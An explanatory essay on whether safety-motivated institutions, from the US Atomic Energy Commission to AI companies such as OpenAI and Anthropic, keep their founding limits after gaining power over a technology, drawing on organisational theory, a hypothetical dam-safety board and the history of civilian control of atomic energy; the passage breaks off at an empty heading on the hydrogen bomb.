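# Whether safety-motivated institutions keep their original stance after gaining power over a technology

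## What does it mean for a safety-motivated institution to keep its stance?

A safety-motivated institution is one founded, or given a role, to limit the power of those who control a technology or the harm they can do. The United States Congress created one in 1946, when it transferred atomic weapons from the Army to a civilian commission. Campaigners for civil liberties on computer networks founded another in 1990, and the founders of the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic named the dangers of AI among their reasons for starting them. Several such institutions later controlled or influenced the technology they had wanted to restrain. The question is whether they then held themselves to the limits they had wanted for others.

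An institution's *stance* is the set of limits it set out to impose on others and on itself, as shown by its founding documents and early decisions. A stance is narrower than a mission. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI gave its mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence, meaning systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. Almost any course of action fits that mission. OpenAI also promised in the Charter that if a safety-conscious project with compatible values comes close to building such a system first, it will stop competing with that project and start helping it. This promise is part of OpenAI's stance because it sets a limit that the company could break.

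A *costly choice* is a decision where keeping the stance would lose the institution money, power, speed or allies. *Drift* is a change of stance caused by the institution's new position of power rather than by new evidence about the danger.

Management scholars use the word "drift" differently. Grimes, Williams and Zhao, in *Anchors Aweigh*, define mission drift as a gap that outsiders perceive between what an organisation does and what they take it to be, and argue that such a shift can benefit the organisation. Varendh-Mansson, Wry and Szafarz (2020), in *Anchors Aweigh?*, replied that this definition blurs drift into ordinary strategic change, because earlier work had treated drift as slow, unintended and often visible only in hindsight. They added that most organisations have several goals, and that when an organisation blends them, observers have no fixed point to measure from. For example,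 a start-up that spends more on basic research may be neglecting its products or preparing better ones. A company that wants AI to be safe and also wants to lead the field is just as hard to judge, since its managers can describe almost any acceleration as loyalty to the mission. Measuring from limits instead of goals removes much of this difficulty, though people can still disagree about what a limit meant.

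An institution can drift, in the sense used here, without anyone acting in bad faith. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes how a practice that breaks a safety norm comes to look normal because no disaster follows, while everyone involved sincerely believes that things are safe. That process counts as drift if the pressure behind it comes from the institution's new position.

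### Four technologies and their controllers

At the end of the Second World War, the US Army ran the Manhattan Project, with plants and laboratories in thirteen states. The bomb itself was a danger, and many of the scientists who had built it also saw danger in permanent military control over the research. According to the Nuclear Museum, they formed a federation in November 1945 to press for civilian control. The Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* describes a sometimes bitter debate that ended on 1 August 1946, when President Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, which moved authority from the Army to a five-member Atomic Energy Commission.

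In the dispute over encryption, officials feared codes that would defeat lawful wiretaps, while their opponents feared a state that could read everyone's messages. Until the 1970s the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service, had most of the knowledge of encryption and most of the control over policy, according to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996). The government could refuse export licences for strong encryption, and in the late 1970s the NSA put a secrecy order on a university professor's patent application. In 1993 the White House proposed a telephone encryption chip with a spare key held in escrow, so that police could decrypt calls.

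Internet naming looks less dangerous. The domain name system translates names, such as those ending in .com, into the numbers that computers use to find each other. According to NTIA's *Management of Internet Names and Addresses* (1998), the computer scientist Jon Postel headed the office that allotted the numbers in 1998, under a contract with the US Defense Department's research agency. A private company, Network Solutions, registered the .com names and kept the master list of top-level domains, under an agreement with another federal agency. Whoever edits that list can decide which domains exist for ordinary users, and can favour friends. The Department of Commerce, which oversaw the handover to a new non-profit corporation, told a congressional committee that it shared the committee's wish to prevent "capture by a self-interested faction". The Internet Engineering Task Force, an open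 body of engineers, was separately responsible for the technical standards beneath the names.

The founders of OpenAI feared that one company, Google, would control advanced AI. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* opens in May 2015 with Sam Altman telling Elon Musk that stopping AI was almost certainly impossible, and that it would be good for "someone other than Google" to develop it first. Musk wrote the next year that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, was causing him "extreme mental stress".

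### Three routes to power

A public agency usually gains power over a technology when a government puts it in control. The change has a date and a statute, which makes it easier to compare the agency's stance before and after. Once in charge, the agency has a budget and a jurisdiction to lose.

A campaign group or a standards body more often gains power through a seat in negotiations. Ministers or companies invite its people to take part and listen to them, and it can lose that access. The founders of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for civil liberties on computer networks, were unusually frank about the general problem of keeping an organisation to its purpose. Kapor and Barlow (1990) hoped to escape the sclerosis they saw in organisations trying to last, and promised to raise resources for specific purposes "rather than finding purposes to match our resources".

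A company can build the technology itself because its founders think the safest way to restrain a dangerous technology is to own the best version of it. Altman's first email contains an early form of the rival argument, the claim that restraint is pointless or harmful because less careful rivals will go ahead anyway. Companies tend to make their promises before they face the high cost of building. OpenAI (2024) recounts that its leaders founded it as a non-profit in 2015 and realised early in 2017 that they would need billions of dollars for computing.

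Some bodies combine these routes. The US government designed the job of managing internet names, then looked for a private corporation with an international board to do it. That corporation, ICANN, is a controller like an agency, but it has no statute of its own and no legislature above it.

### Four outcomes

The plainest outcome is that the institution keeps its stance and pays what keeping it costs.

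An institution may also revise its stance openly and give reasons, as Anthropic recently did with its Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules on the safeguards its models require. *Silent Revision* (2026) reprints the first version, in which Anthropic committed to pausing whenever its ability to scale up its models outran its ability to follow its own safety procedures. Anthropic dropped that unilateral promise in version 3.0, explaining that it wanted commitments that were difficult but still achievable "in the current environment". An open revision can be a sound response to evidence or it can be drift, but its openness makes it possible to find out which.

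Displacement is harder to see than open renunciation, because the institution's officers may go on quoting the stance while exceptions, redefinitions and softer wording remove its substance. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) tracked updates to xAI's and Google DeepMind's safety policies and found that some commitments became weaker or vaguer with no clear justification. It acknowledges that some changes may reflect learning, or may affect only the published document and leave internal practice as strict as before. Outsiders cannot tell whether either explanation holds without a log of the reasons for each change.

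In the remaining outcome, the people who hold the stance keep it, but someone more powerful overrules them and they lose their positions. The institution then behaves differently because different people work there. An observer who compared only its early and late conduct would wrongly conclude that people there had changed their minds.

### A test for drift

1. **Find the founding text.** Look for the earliest document that sets a limit, and read the early decisions alongside it. With OpenAI this takes some care. Fortune (2026) compared the company's official filings year by year, and the wording of 2016 has OpenAI pursuing its goal "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The 2018 Charter already presents itself as the product of two years' refinement, and heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) describes a newer set of principles from Altman. Private papers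 can also show that a public promise was never quite the stance. OpenAI began with a reputation for sharing its research, but Ilya Sutskever, its leading scientist, told the other founders in January 2016 that it would make sense to be less open as the technology came closer, and that sharing everything suited recruitment in the meantime. A later retreat from publishing therefore departs from what the public had heard, and rather less from what the founders intended.

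2. **Find a later costly choice.** It should fall after the institution gained power, and the stance should point clearly one way. The search favours dramatic cases, since quarrels and resignations leave more paper behind than quiet steadiness does.

3. **Ask who decided, and for what stated reason.** A decision by the body that stands to gain deserves more suspicion than one that a court or regulator also had to approve. AI companies at present mostly decide alone. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) finds that they define the risks, choose the tests, judge their own results and revise their commitments unilaterally, with no forum to which they must justify themselves.

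4. **Ask what the reason is about.** New evidence about the danger supports a revision. A new budget, a new market or a new set of allies points to drift.

The test must involve a sacrifice, because an institution that has kept its stance and one that has quietly dropped it will act alike when keeping it requires none. As a hypothetical example, suppose that 95 per cent of institutions that kept their stance would sign a popular safety pledge, as would 90 per cent of those that dropped it. An observer who initially thought an institution equally likely to be in either group would, after seeing it sign, put the chance that it had kept its stance at 51 per cent. Now suppose that 80 per cent of the first group but only 20 per cent of the second would make a choice that costs a fifth of their income. Seeing an institution make that choice would raise the observer's estimate from 50 to 80 per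 cent.

CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, applies related reasoning to signals between governments and companies. It defines a costly signal as a statement or act whose sender will lose something by backing down, and it counts public commitments as one kind, called "tying hands". Such a pledge may bind a company later, but signing it requires little at the time. From 2023, several AI companies signed voluntary commitments to the White House. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored their conduct on eight of these. At least one company earned full marks on six of them, and at least one earned zero on five. The scores rest on public information, so a zero may sometimes mean that a company did not disclose what it did, but the differences in scores could not have been predicted from the signatures alone.

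Reasonable people will disagree about step 4, partly because some evidence is secret. In the 1970s the NSA recommended changes to a commercial encryption standard, and critics suspected sabotage. The cut in key length from 128 to 56 bits did weaken the standard. But the National Research Council reports that other NSA changes appear to have strengthened it against a form of attack that few outsiders then knew about. Critics who didn't know about that attack could not have told whether the NSA had a good or bad reason for those changes.

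The argument from rivals is even harder to judge. It gives no reason to think the technology is less dangerous, but a careless rival is itself a danger, and learning that one has pulled ahead could justify a change of course. OpenAI's founders were thinking about Google from the first email, and they wrote their promise to stop competing and assist with a race in mind. If such founders later drop a limit because rivals exist, they are citing something they knew when they set it. The more likely change is in how much they would give up by keeping the limit. If they can point to something they have learned since, the change may be justified. It also helps to check whether an institution's revisions ever make its rules stricter, since real evidence about a danger should sometimes do that.

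### The dam-safety board

Suppose a dam fails and floods a village. Parliament creates a Dam Safety Board to regulate the companies that run the country's other dams. Under the Board's charter, when seepage through a dam passes 40 litres a second, the operator must lower the reservoir by five metres until engineers find the cause. The Board enforces this rule for eight years, despite loud complaints about lost electricity sales. Then two of the companies go bankrupt, and Parliament gives the Board their six dams to run. Soon, electricity sales from those dams pay for most of the Board's staff, including its inspectors.

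For six years, no reading at the Board's own dams exceeds 15 litres, and the Board accurately reports perfect compliance. This is almost no evidence that it has kept its stance, because the rule has not yet required it to act. In the seventh year, the reading at one dam reaches 55 litres. Lowering the reservoir would cost nine million, a sixth of the Board's annual income. The founding text is clear and the choice is costly, so the remaining questions are who decides and why.

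If the Board lowers the water, it has kept its stance. It may also raise the threshold for that dam without drifting if it drills into the foundations, finds that the water is passing through sound rock, publishes the data and lets outside engineers check it. The case that it has not drifted is stronger if the same survey also leads it to cut the threshold to 25 litres at an older earth dam, at its own expense.

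The Board might also raise the threshold on the ground that, if it sells less power, private operators with worse dams will sell more. It would be revising the rule openly, but because of its place in the market. The private operators were already there when Parliament wrote the rule, and nobody has learned anything new about seepage since then. The revision would therefore be drift, unless the Board can show that the private dams have since become more dangerous and that its own restraint would put more people below them.

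Suppose instead that the rule stays in the charter, but the Board's managers classify the reading as provisional until they can repeat it after the winter sales season. They do the same the next year, and in the same month they fine a private operator whose dam reads 45. Nobody has renounced the rule, and the chairman still quotes the charter in speeches, but the Board no longer applies the limit to itself. An observer can detect this kind of displacement only by comparing the readings with the water levels.

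Finally, the Board may vote to lower the reservoir, and the energy minister may then reverse the vote and replace the chairman and two members. The old members kept their stance to the end, but the new Board keeps the water high, so the dam is no safer.

An institution can keep its stance and still be wrong. The founders may have picked the 40-litre threshold in a hurry, with the drowned village in mind, and a Board that kept to it through a drought might empty a town's water supply to prevent a failure that was never going to happen. An institution that drifts may arrive at a better rule by accident. We can use documents and dates to check whether an institution kept its stance, but engineers have to judge whether the stance was right, and they may not know for decades.

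Twenty safe years with a full reservoir would not prove the managers right either. When the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds into its flight in January 1986, NASA's engineers had recorded erosion in the booster seals on earlier flights. Barkett and colleagues describe how each safe return had made the next launch easier to approve.

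## Why might power change an institution's aims?

NASA's managers grew used to the erosion in the booster seals without gaining any new power. Other explanations attribute the change to power itself, or to the money, staff and allies that come with it. Scholars developed most of these explanations by studying political parties, trade unions, a dam-building agency and railway regulators, and they disagree about who causes the change. Some blame the leaders, while others blame the recruits, the allies or the regulated industry. The disagreement has practical consequences, because a rule keeping founders in office for life would help if recruits were the problem but do harm if the founders were.

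### The indispensable leader

Robert Michels, a German-born sociologist, was an active member of the German Social Democratic Party from 1902 to 1907, according to Jacobin's *Robert Michels Was a Flawed Theorist of Political Oligarchy* (2024). The party campaigned for democracy in the state, so Michels reasoned in his 1911 study that if a few people ruled even there, they would probably rule anywhere.

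Michels argues in *Oligarchy*, an extract from the English edition of his study, that an organization of ten thousand members has to elect delegates because its members cannot meet often enough to run it. At first the members control the delegates closely. Leagues of Italian farm workers required a chief to win four-fifths of the vote, and their representative could not open wage talks without a written authority signed by every member. As the work comes to require legal knowledge and practice at public speaking, members can no longer pick delegates by lot, as some early English unions had done. The delegates become full-time officials who know things the members don't, and they start to treat the post as their own property.

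By then the members need the officials more than the officials need the members' approval. In 1906, 24 of the 27 socialist deputies in the Italian chamber resigned their seats in a quarrel with the party's rank and file over the general strike, and voters re-elected all but three of them.

The last step matters most for an institution's aims. A metalworker who has become a party secretary owes his income and standing to the party, and he would lose both if the police dissolved it. He therefore avoids the risks that the founders took. The party grows more cautious while its programme stays revolutionary. Michels summarised the law as "Who says organization, says oligarchy", and he predicted that leaders' power would rise in direct proportion to the organisation's size. He did not think that finding better people would solve the problem. He wrote that socialists often sincerely believed that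 "a new elite of politicians will keep faith better than did the old".

In 1914 the party's deputies voted to fund a war of the kind the party had long promised to oppose, which fits the theory. But many ordinary members also supported the war, so the deputies may have been following them.

Critics dispute both Michels's theory and the usual reading of it. Jacobin calls him a flawed theorist but grants that professional functionaries at least tend to dominate large parties. May's *Democracy, Organization, Michels* argues that he in fact gave a favourable account of how organisation and democracy fit together. The "iron law" that others took from him claims both that a few people end up in control and that they then change what the organisation is for. The first can happen without the second, so a safety-motivated institution could come under the control of a few people and still keep its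 original aims. Many such institutions never promised to be democratic anyway.

### Michels's law in 683 wikis

Michels relied on one main case and on anecdotes. *Laboratories of Oligarchy?* (Shaw and Hill, 2014) studied 683 wikis, which are websites that volunteers write and edit together, using a timed record of every contribution. Wikia hosted all of them, and most covered things like video games, television series and films. The iron law should be most likely to fail in wikis, because a wiki can freely appoint as many administrators as it likes. Administrators are the users who can delete pages, lock them and block other people.

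The two researchers started with 76,473 wikis and kept the one per cent with the most contributors, except for some with corrupted data. They split each wiki's history into weeks, which gave 146,858 observations. They then examined how three outcomes varied with the number of registered contributors, controlling for the wiki's age, its number of pages and administrators, and its activity that week.

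A wiki's odds of adding an administrator in a given week were 19 per cent lower when it had about 2.7 times as many contributors. Seattle Wiki, a guide to the city, appointed no administrators between late 2005 and the end of the data in 2010, although it kept gaining contributors.

As a wiki's membership grew, its administrators also made more edits to the pages where it makes its rules, even after allowing for the total amount of such work, while other users did not.

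To see whether leaders' aims had diverged from members', Shaw and Hill counted how often administrators undid the work of experienced contributors. They treated users as experienced if at least five of their edits had survived and no more than a quarter of their edits had been undone, which excluded most vandals and spammers. These reversals also rose as wikis grew.

All three results are in the direction Michels predicted, but the last two effects are tiny. Shaw and Hill write that 1 per cent more accounts goes with 3 per cent more rule-page edits by administrators and 5 per cent more reversals. Their coefficients, 0.025 and 0.045 on logarithmic scales, imply increases about a hundred times smaller, so a wiki that doubled its accounts would see rises of roughly 2 and 3 per cent. They acknowledge that for a typical wiki the change amounts to fractions of an edit per week, and that it is close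 to flat over much of the range.

Undone edits are also a weak measure of changed aims, because they show that people disagreed but not whose aims changed. Suppose the founders of a wiki about a television series banned invented plots, and a thousand newcomers arrive who enjoy writing them. An administrator who deletes the plots is enforcing the founders' rule, but her deletions would still add to the study's evidence of oligarchy. So the study is fairly good evidence that early members hold on to formal power, but poor evidence that they abandon their original aims.

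Shaw and Hill warn that their findings are averages and may not apply to other kinds of project, and note that a few of their wikis looked much more democratic than the rest. *Deconstructing written rules and hierarchy in peer produced software communities* (2022), a study of open-source software, which volunteers also write together, described it as still unclear whether such projects follow the same pattern.

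### Organisations that resisted

The sociologists Mayer Zald and Roberta Ash disputed Michels's iron law of oligarchy in *Social Movement Organizations* (1966). They accepted that movements often acquire officials and that officials often become cautious, but denied that either step was inevitable. They argued that much depends on why members belong, since people who join for pay or companionship will tolerate a change of aims that people who join for the cause will not. Entry requirements also matter, because an organisation that is hard to join has less need to please the surrounding public. Contrary to Michels, they also argued that rule by a few makes an organisation more radical if its leaders care more about the cause than its members do.

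Kim Voss and Rachel Sherman also found reversals in *Breaking the Iron Law of Oligarchy* (2000), which compared local American unions that had returned to aggressive organising with others that had changed little. The revived locals had gone through a political crisis that brought in new leaders. Some of these leaders had been activists outside the labour movement and saw its decline as a reason to change, and the parent union also pressed for change. On this account, an organisation recovers its purpose when outsiders come in with backing from above, and a comfortable local left alone has little reason to reform.

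In *Overcoming Oligarchy* (2006), Paul Osterman studied a network of community organisations in the American Southwest. A small leadership held authority, yet members stayed active and the network kept its aims. Osterman credited a culture that taught members to argue with their leaders and to see themselves as able to act. He chose a network that had kept its purpose, so we can't tell from his study how often others with the same culture lose theirs. Shaw and Hill recall an older exception, the American printers' union of the 1950s. Seymour Martin Lipset and his colleagues attributed its democracy to members' habit of taking part in union life at every level.

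None of these organisations had taken control of something it used to oppose, but they do show that rule by a few and the loss of the founding aim can occur separately.

### New staff and old rules

An institution can lose its original stance through hiring, even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose 45 of an institution's 50 staff (90 per cent) are committed, meaning that they would accept a serious loss to keep its founding limits. The institution gains power and money and grows to 500 staff. Because the jobs now offer good pay and some prestige, only 30 per cent of the 450 newcomers, or 135 people, are committed in the same sense. That leaves 180 committed staff out of 500, or 36 per cent.

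The institution has four times as many committed people as before, but they are now a minority of the staff. They lost their majority early, when the staff passed 150. If the institution picked five staff at random to make a choice that required sacrifice, the chance that most of them were committed would have fallen from over 99 per cent to 25 per cent.

The committed share can fall without growth, though growth speeds this up. If the institution had stayed at 50 staff, with a tenth leaving each year regardless of their views and 30 per cent of the replacements committed, the share would still have dropped to about 51 per cent after ten years. The result depends mostly on whom the institution hires, and power changes who applies. If 60 per cent of the newcomers had been committed, the share at 500 staff would have been 63 per cent.

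The closed circle of leaders that Michels described could also protect an institution's original aims. If the first 45 people keep the senior posts, they can keep the founding limits in place even if the staff would vote to drop them, a possibility Zald and Ash raised. Newcomers might object that the founders had hired for zeal and were now hiring for competence, and sometimes they would be right.

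Robert Merton, another sociologist, described a different kind of loss in *Bureaucratic Structure and Personality* (1940). An agency needs its officials to act predictably, so it trains and promotes people who follow rules. The officials come to value the rules for their own sake and apply them even in unusual cases where a rule defeats its purpose. Merton's example was Bernt Balchen, a Norwegian pilot who flew for an American expedition to Antarctica. Officials ruled that he could not become a citizen yet because the expedition had interrupted his continuous residence in the United States.

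In goal displacement, means become ends. A safety inspectorate affected by it would fine operators for late forms and keep immaculate files, but fail to ask about a danger that the forms did not mention. An outsider who measured its strictness by the number of penalties would think it was working well. Merton's argument implies that strictness about procedure can survive, and even increase, after an institution has stopped pursuing its purpose. An observer therefore has to look for a case in which following the procedure and serving the purpose required different actions.

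### Allies and what they want in return

Philip Selznick's *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949) describes how the need for local support changed the policies of the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a government-owned electricity agency. The TVA had the declared aim of involving local people in its decisions, an idea championed by David Lilienthal, who led the agency before he became the first chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission. In Selznick's account, a new agency has enemies and needs local support, so it gives people who already have influence a part in its decisions. He called this co-optation. Those people have interests of their own, and the agency bends its policy to keep them friendly. The TVA's allies were the state agricultural colleges and the better-off farmers around them. The agency came to side with them against federal programmes for poorer farmers, and it retreated from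 a plan to keep the land around its reservoirs in public hands.

Hinings, Greenwood and Meyer (2018), in *Dusty Books?*, draw attention to a distinction that most people who cite Selznick overlook. Co-optation that shares real power tends to be informal, because the agency would find it awkward to admit that it was yielding. Formal co-optation, which gives people seats and titles, more often shares the symbols of authority and the burden of responsibility. An observer who counts the industry members on an advisory board may therefore misjudge the industry's influence, and a campaigner who accepts a seat may misjudge their own. If Selznick was right, the campaigner takes on some of the blame but gains little power, while the agency does its real bargaining with people who have no seat.

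*Desperately Seeking Selznick* tested part of this with five years of performance data from 500 organisations, and found that the partners in an organisation's network can lead it to favour its better-off clients. This fits Selznick's account, but it does not show that the organisations originally had different aims, and a change of aims was central to his argument.

Selznick's history is also open to dispute. *Power Plays*, a later study of the TVA's early years, re-examines his book and explains the agency's development through conflict: quarrels within the New Deal, the politics of policy networks and ruthless domination. On that reading, winning fights may have shaped the TVA as much as the need to please its allies did. Selznick's account therefore suggests watching for a weak agency giving way to its allies, while *Power Plays* suggests watching for an agency becoming so strong that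 fewer people can stop it.

### Regulators and the industries they regulate

The political scientist Marver Bernstein argued in *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955) that regulatory commissions go through a life cycle. Public anger about some abuse builds, often for many years, until the legislature sets up a commission. The young commission is energetic but inexperienced, and the industry it regulates has better lawyers. The public, believing that it has won, stops paying attention. In maturity the commission hears mainly from the industry, relies on precedent and tries to avoid conflict. In old age it protects the firms it was meant to police, until a scandal or disaster starts the cycle again. If Bernstein was right, regulators should become less strict in the years after the founding crisis and stricter again after the next one.

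In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler treated regulation as something an industry acquires for its own benefit, so in his account regulators have no early public-spirited period to lose. The state can offer firms things they cannot easily get for themselves, such as subsidies, barriers against newcomers and control over prices. The firms are few and each has a lot at stake, so they organise, while most of their many customers lose too little to notice. Politicians need votes and money, so they respond to organised groups. One of his examples was state limits on the weight of trucks, which railways had reason to welcome because trucks competed with them.

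If Stigler was right about an agency, its aims never changed. Its founding statements did not reflect them, and its decisions should favour the industry from the first year. Bernstein's account allows for a real stance that later decayed, so an agency's early decisions help to distinguish the two theories. However, both theories can too easily explain some facts that seem to contradict them. Bernstein could explain a lapse into leniency as old age and a burst of severity as rebirth, and a determined follower of Stigler could find some firm that benefited from almost any rule.

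In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss argued that too many writers see a decision that pleases an industry and conclude that the industry has captured the regulator. A drug agency that approves a medicine pleases its maker, but the medicine may also work. Carpenter and Moss said that anyone alleging capture should explain what the public interest required and be ready to defend that account. They should also show that policy moved away from the public interest and towards the industry's, and that the industry tried to bring this about by means that could plausibly have worked. The secrecy of informal influence makes this demanding standard even harder to meet, but the standard guards against the most common mistake in this field, treating every change of mind by a regulator as capture. Claims of drift need the same care, although an institution can drift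 without industry pressure.

### The argument from rivals

Leaders seldom admit to the pressures described so far, and may not notice them. But they openly, and often proudly, make the rival argument, which is that someone else will build the dangerous technology anyway and would be less careful, so the world is safer if their own institution builds it too and gets there first.

The argument that a careful party should join the race to build a dangerous technology can fail, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the chance of a disaster is 20 per cent if only a careless rival builds the technology, and 15 per cent if a careful party takes the lead. On those figures, the careful party should join. But suppose its arrival also frightens the rival into hurrying, and both sides test less than they would have, which adds 6 points to the risk. Joining then produces a risk of 21 per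 cent, one point higher than if the careful party had stayed out, even though it kept its promise to be careful.

The argument goes through only if the benefit of careful leadership, multiplied by the chance of actually getting the lead, is greater than the risk added by the extra racing. With *p* for the chance of leading and *a* for the added risk in percentage points, joining lowers the risk when

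*p* × (20 − 15) > *a*.

The careful party needs better than a 40 per cent chance of leading when *a* is 2, and no value of *p* is high enough when *a* is 6. This assumes that a careful party that joins but fails to lead does no good, which may be too harsh. It might invent precautions that the rival copies, or show a regulator which rules are feasible, and any such benefit belongs on the left-hand side. The added risk may also be close to zero if the rival was already going as fast as it could. So the argument is sometimes sound, and people who use it aren't necessarily hypocrites.

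An institution's stance can still weaken after a sound decision to join. Suppose *a* is 2 and the careful party is certain to lead, so that joining lowers the risk from 20 to 17 per cent. Its precautions reduce the risk by 5 points, but they take time. When the rival catches up, the careful party drops a fifth of them to stay ahead, which adds a point of risk. This seems reasonable, because it joined in order to lead. After three such cuts the risk is back at 20 per cent, and after a fourth it is higher than if the party had never joined. At every stage, its managers could truthfully say that they were still more careful than the rival.

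Every company can also make this argument at the same time. A third company can judge the first two careless and enter the race for the same reason, and so can a fourth. Each new entrant adds pressure to move quickly, but only one company can lead.

Nobody can measure any of these quantities, and the people who estimate them usually want to build the technology. This gives them a motive to rate their own care highly and to suppose that the rival would have hurried anyway. Sometimes the rival drops out, which gives a cleaner test. Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project because they feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. When it became clear that Germany would not have one, the physicist Joseph Rotblat left, but nearly all of his colleagues stayed. Some had found other reasons by then, such as ending the war with Japan.

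While the rival still exists, an institution's response to regulation is another check on its motives. If it builds only because others will, it should welcome a limit that binds everyone, itself included, because that limit removes its reason for racing. Stigler's work suggests caution, since established firms also like rules that mainly burden newcomers. Support for regulation is therefore stronger evidence of the institution's motives when the rule would slow the institution itself down.

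### Predictions

These explanations imply different outcomes when a safety-motivated institution gains power, and historical cases can count for or against each.

1. If Michels was right, retreats follow growth in staff and budget, and the leaders who carry them out are people the institution believes it cannot do without. An institution that grew enormously and still made a costly choice in favour of its stance would count against him.
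2. If new recruits are the cause, early staff should object to a retreat and later staff should mostly accept it. Founders who lead the retreat themselves would point elsewhere.
3. If Merton was right, an institution will go on enforcing its procedures in cases where they no longer reduce the danger.
4. If Selznick was right, a change of policy will favour the particular allies whose support the institution needed, and it will show up in private dealings before anyone edits the founding text.
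5. Bernstein's life cycle requires a strict early period, a slow softening and a recovery after a disaster. Stigler's theory requires softness from the start.
6. If leaders mean the rival argument sincerely, their limits should loosen as rivals close in and tighten again when rivals fall behind or accept limits of their own.

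## What became of civilian control of atomic energy in the United States?

The scientists who joined the Manhattan Project because they feared a German bomb had some grounds for that fear. German researchers had discovered how to split the uranium atom, which seemed to give Hitler a head start. *The United States Nuclear Weapon Program*, a summary history, describes the Americans organising themselves into research teams to overtake him.

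Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist on the British team, came to the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, early in 1944 and left when that fear lapsed. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalls a dinner that March at which General Leslie Groves, the Army officer in charge of the Manhattan Project, said the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviet Union, then an ally. Rotblat sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944.

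Rotblat later wondered why colleagues who shared his motive had stayed. The reason they gave most often was curiosity about whether their calculations were right. Some hoped that the bomb would end the war with Japan and put off worrying about its use until peace came. Others agreed that the work should stop but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought that these groups together were a minority, and that most scientists on the project were content to let someone else decide what to do with the result.

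Rotblat's departure may have been less simple than he made it sound. Wellerstein (2012), in *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*, reports biographer Andrew Brown's view that Rotblat's superiors also pushed him out. Groves was alarmed that some French scientists on the project wanted to return to Paris and see their old chief, a known Communist. The head of the British team could ease the quarrel by removing everyone who was not British, including Rotblat, who had kept his Polish nationality. Rotblat warned readers that he had left out personal matters of some importance.

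By then, according to CERN Courier, many of the scientists had begun to fear a post-war arms race instead of a German bomb. Few of them stopped work because of this fear, but it gave the scientists a cause after the war.

### The Act of 1946

War Department officials began planning the peacetime management of atomic energy in 1944. In the autumn of 1945, Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced a bill based on those plans. The bill implied military control, and its supporters hoped to push it through Congress quickly. *Controlling the Atom* (Mazuzan and Walker, 1984) describes how atomic scientists and others protested and demanded long public hearings. The Senate responded by creating a special committee under Brien McMahon, a first-term senator from Connecticut, and its members drafted a rival bill. After months of bargaining, Congress passed a version of this bill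 as the Atomic Energy Act of 1946.

The campaigners won their main demand, that civilians run the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). The President would appoint the commissioners to staggered five-year terms. The armed forces got a Military Liaison Committee that could reach the President through the service secretaries. Congress also gave the government a monopoly on fissionable material and the plants that made it, created a special category of secrets called "restricted data", and required a security investigation of everyone who worked for the Commission. Some of the most conservative members of Congress, who had spent their careers fighting big government, championed the monopoly.

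Under the Act, the Commission's main functions were to produce fissionable material and to develop and manufacture weapons as the military required, with peaceful uses second. The scientists had therefore changed who ran the programme, but Congress had given the civilians much the same job the Army had been doing. When the Commission took over in January 1947, it also kept the Army's practice of hiring contractors for most of the work. In 1952 it had about 6,700 employees and 135,000 people working for its contractors (Walker 1992, *Containing the Atom*).

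### The case for a controller that also builds

David Lilienthal, whom Truman chose as the first chairman, had already helped to write a much more restrictive plan. Early in 1946 he led a five-member board of consultants to the State Department, which also included J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed Los Alamos, and three company executives. The board wrote *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), better known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report after Lilienthal and the under-secretary of state who oversaw the work.

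*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* rejected a treaty that would ban atomic weapons and rely on inspectors to enforce the ban. Nations would still run their own plants for concentrating uranium and making plutonium, and each would suspect the others of cheating. The report concluded that this rivalry made inspection unworkable as the only means of control. It proposed giving the dangerous activities to an international authority and leaving only the safer ones to nations. Inspectors would then not have to guess a nation's intentions, because running a prohibited plant would itself be a violation.

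The authority would also have to do research and build reactors. The consultants thought that a body with only police duties would not attract able scientists, and that without them it would fall behind the people it was watching and might not notice when a new process became dangerous.

This is a good argument, and it applies well beyond atomic energy. The critics of the NSA's changes to an encryption standard lacked this kind of knowledge, and a regulator that learns everything from the firms it regulates is in the same position.

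But the argument depended on the authority having no competitor. If one international body ran all the dangerous plants, its engineers could take their time. A national agency that built reactors and bombs would gain the same knowledge, but a foreign rival would give it a reason to hurry.

The consultants acknowledged in *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* that once the plan was in full operation, nearly everything that gave the United States its preferred position would be gone. There were also technical doubts about denaturing, which the plan's safer activities partly relied on. Denaturing means mixing nuclear material with an isotope that makes it hard to use in a bomb. Twelve days after the report was published, a Department of State press notice, also titled *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), announced that Groves had called leading scientists together to reconsider how much safety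 denaturing offered.

Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the United Nations commission on atomic energy, based his official proposal on the report. The Soviet Union did not accept his terms, the United States would not compromise, and the talks stalled before anyone could try the plan. This left the AEC combining development with control in a single country, amid the rivalry that the consultants had wanted to remove.

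According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David E. Lilienthal*, Lilienthal saw by late 1947 and 1948 that hopes of agreement were fading, and as chairman he helped to expand the stockpile of atomic bombs. It would be harsh to call this drift, because the plan needed Soviet consent, Soviet refusal was new information about the danger, and the 1946 Act obliged him to make weapons. He kept trying to reduce secrecy and to keep the bombs in civilian hands. Wellerstein writes that the Commission's leaders tried several times to rebuild the secrecy rules from the ground up and failed, mainly because of three shocks in late 1949 and early 1950: the first Soviet atomic test, the exposure of the spy Klaus Fuchs, and a quarrel over a much larger bomb.

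### The hydrogen bomb

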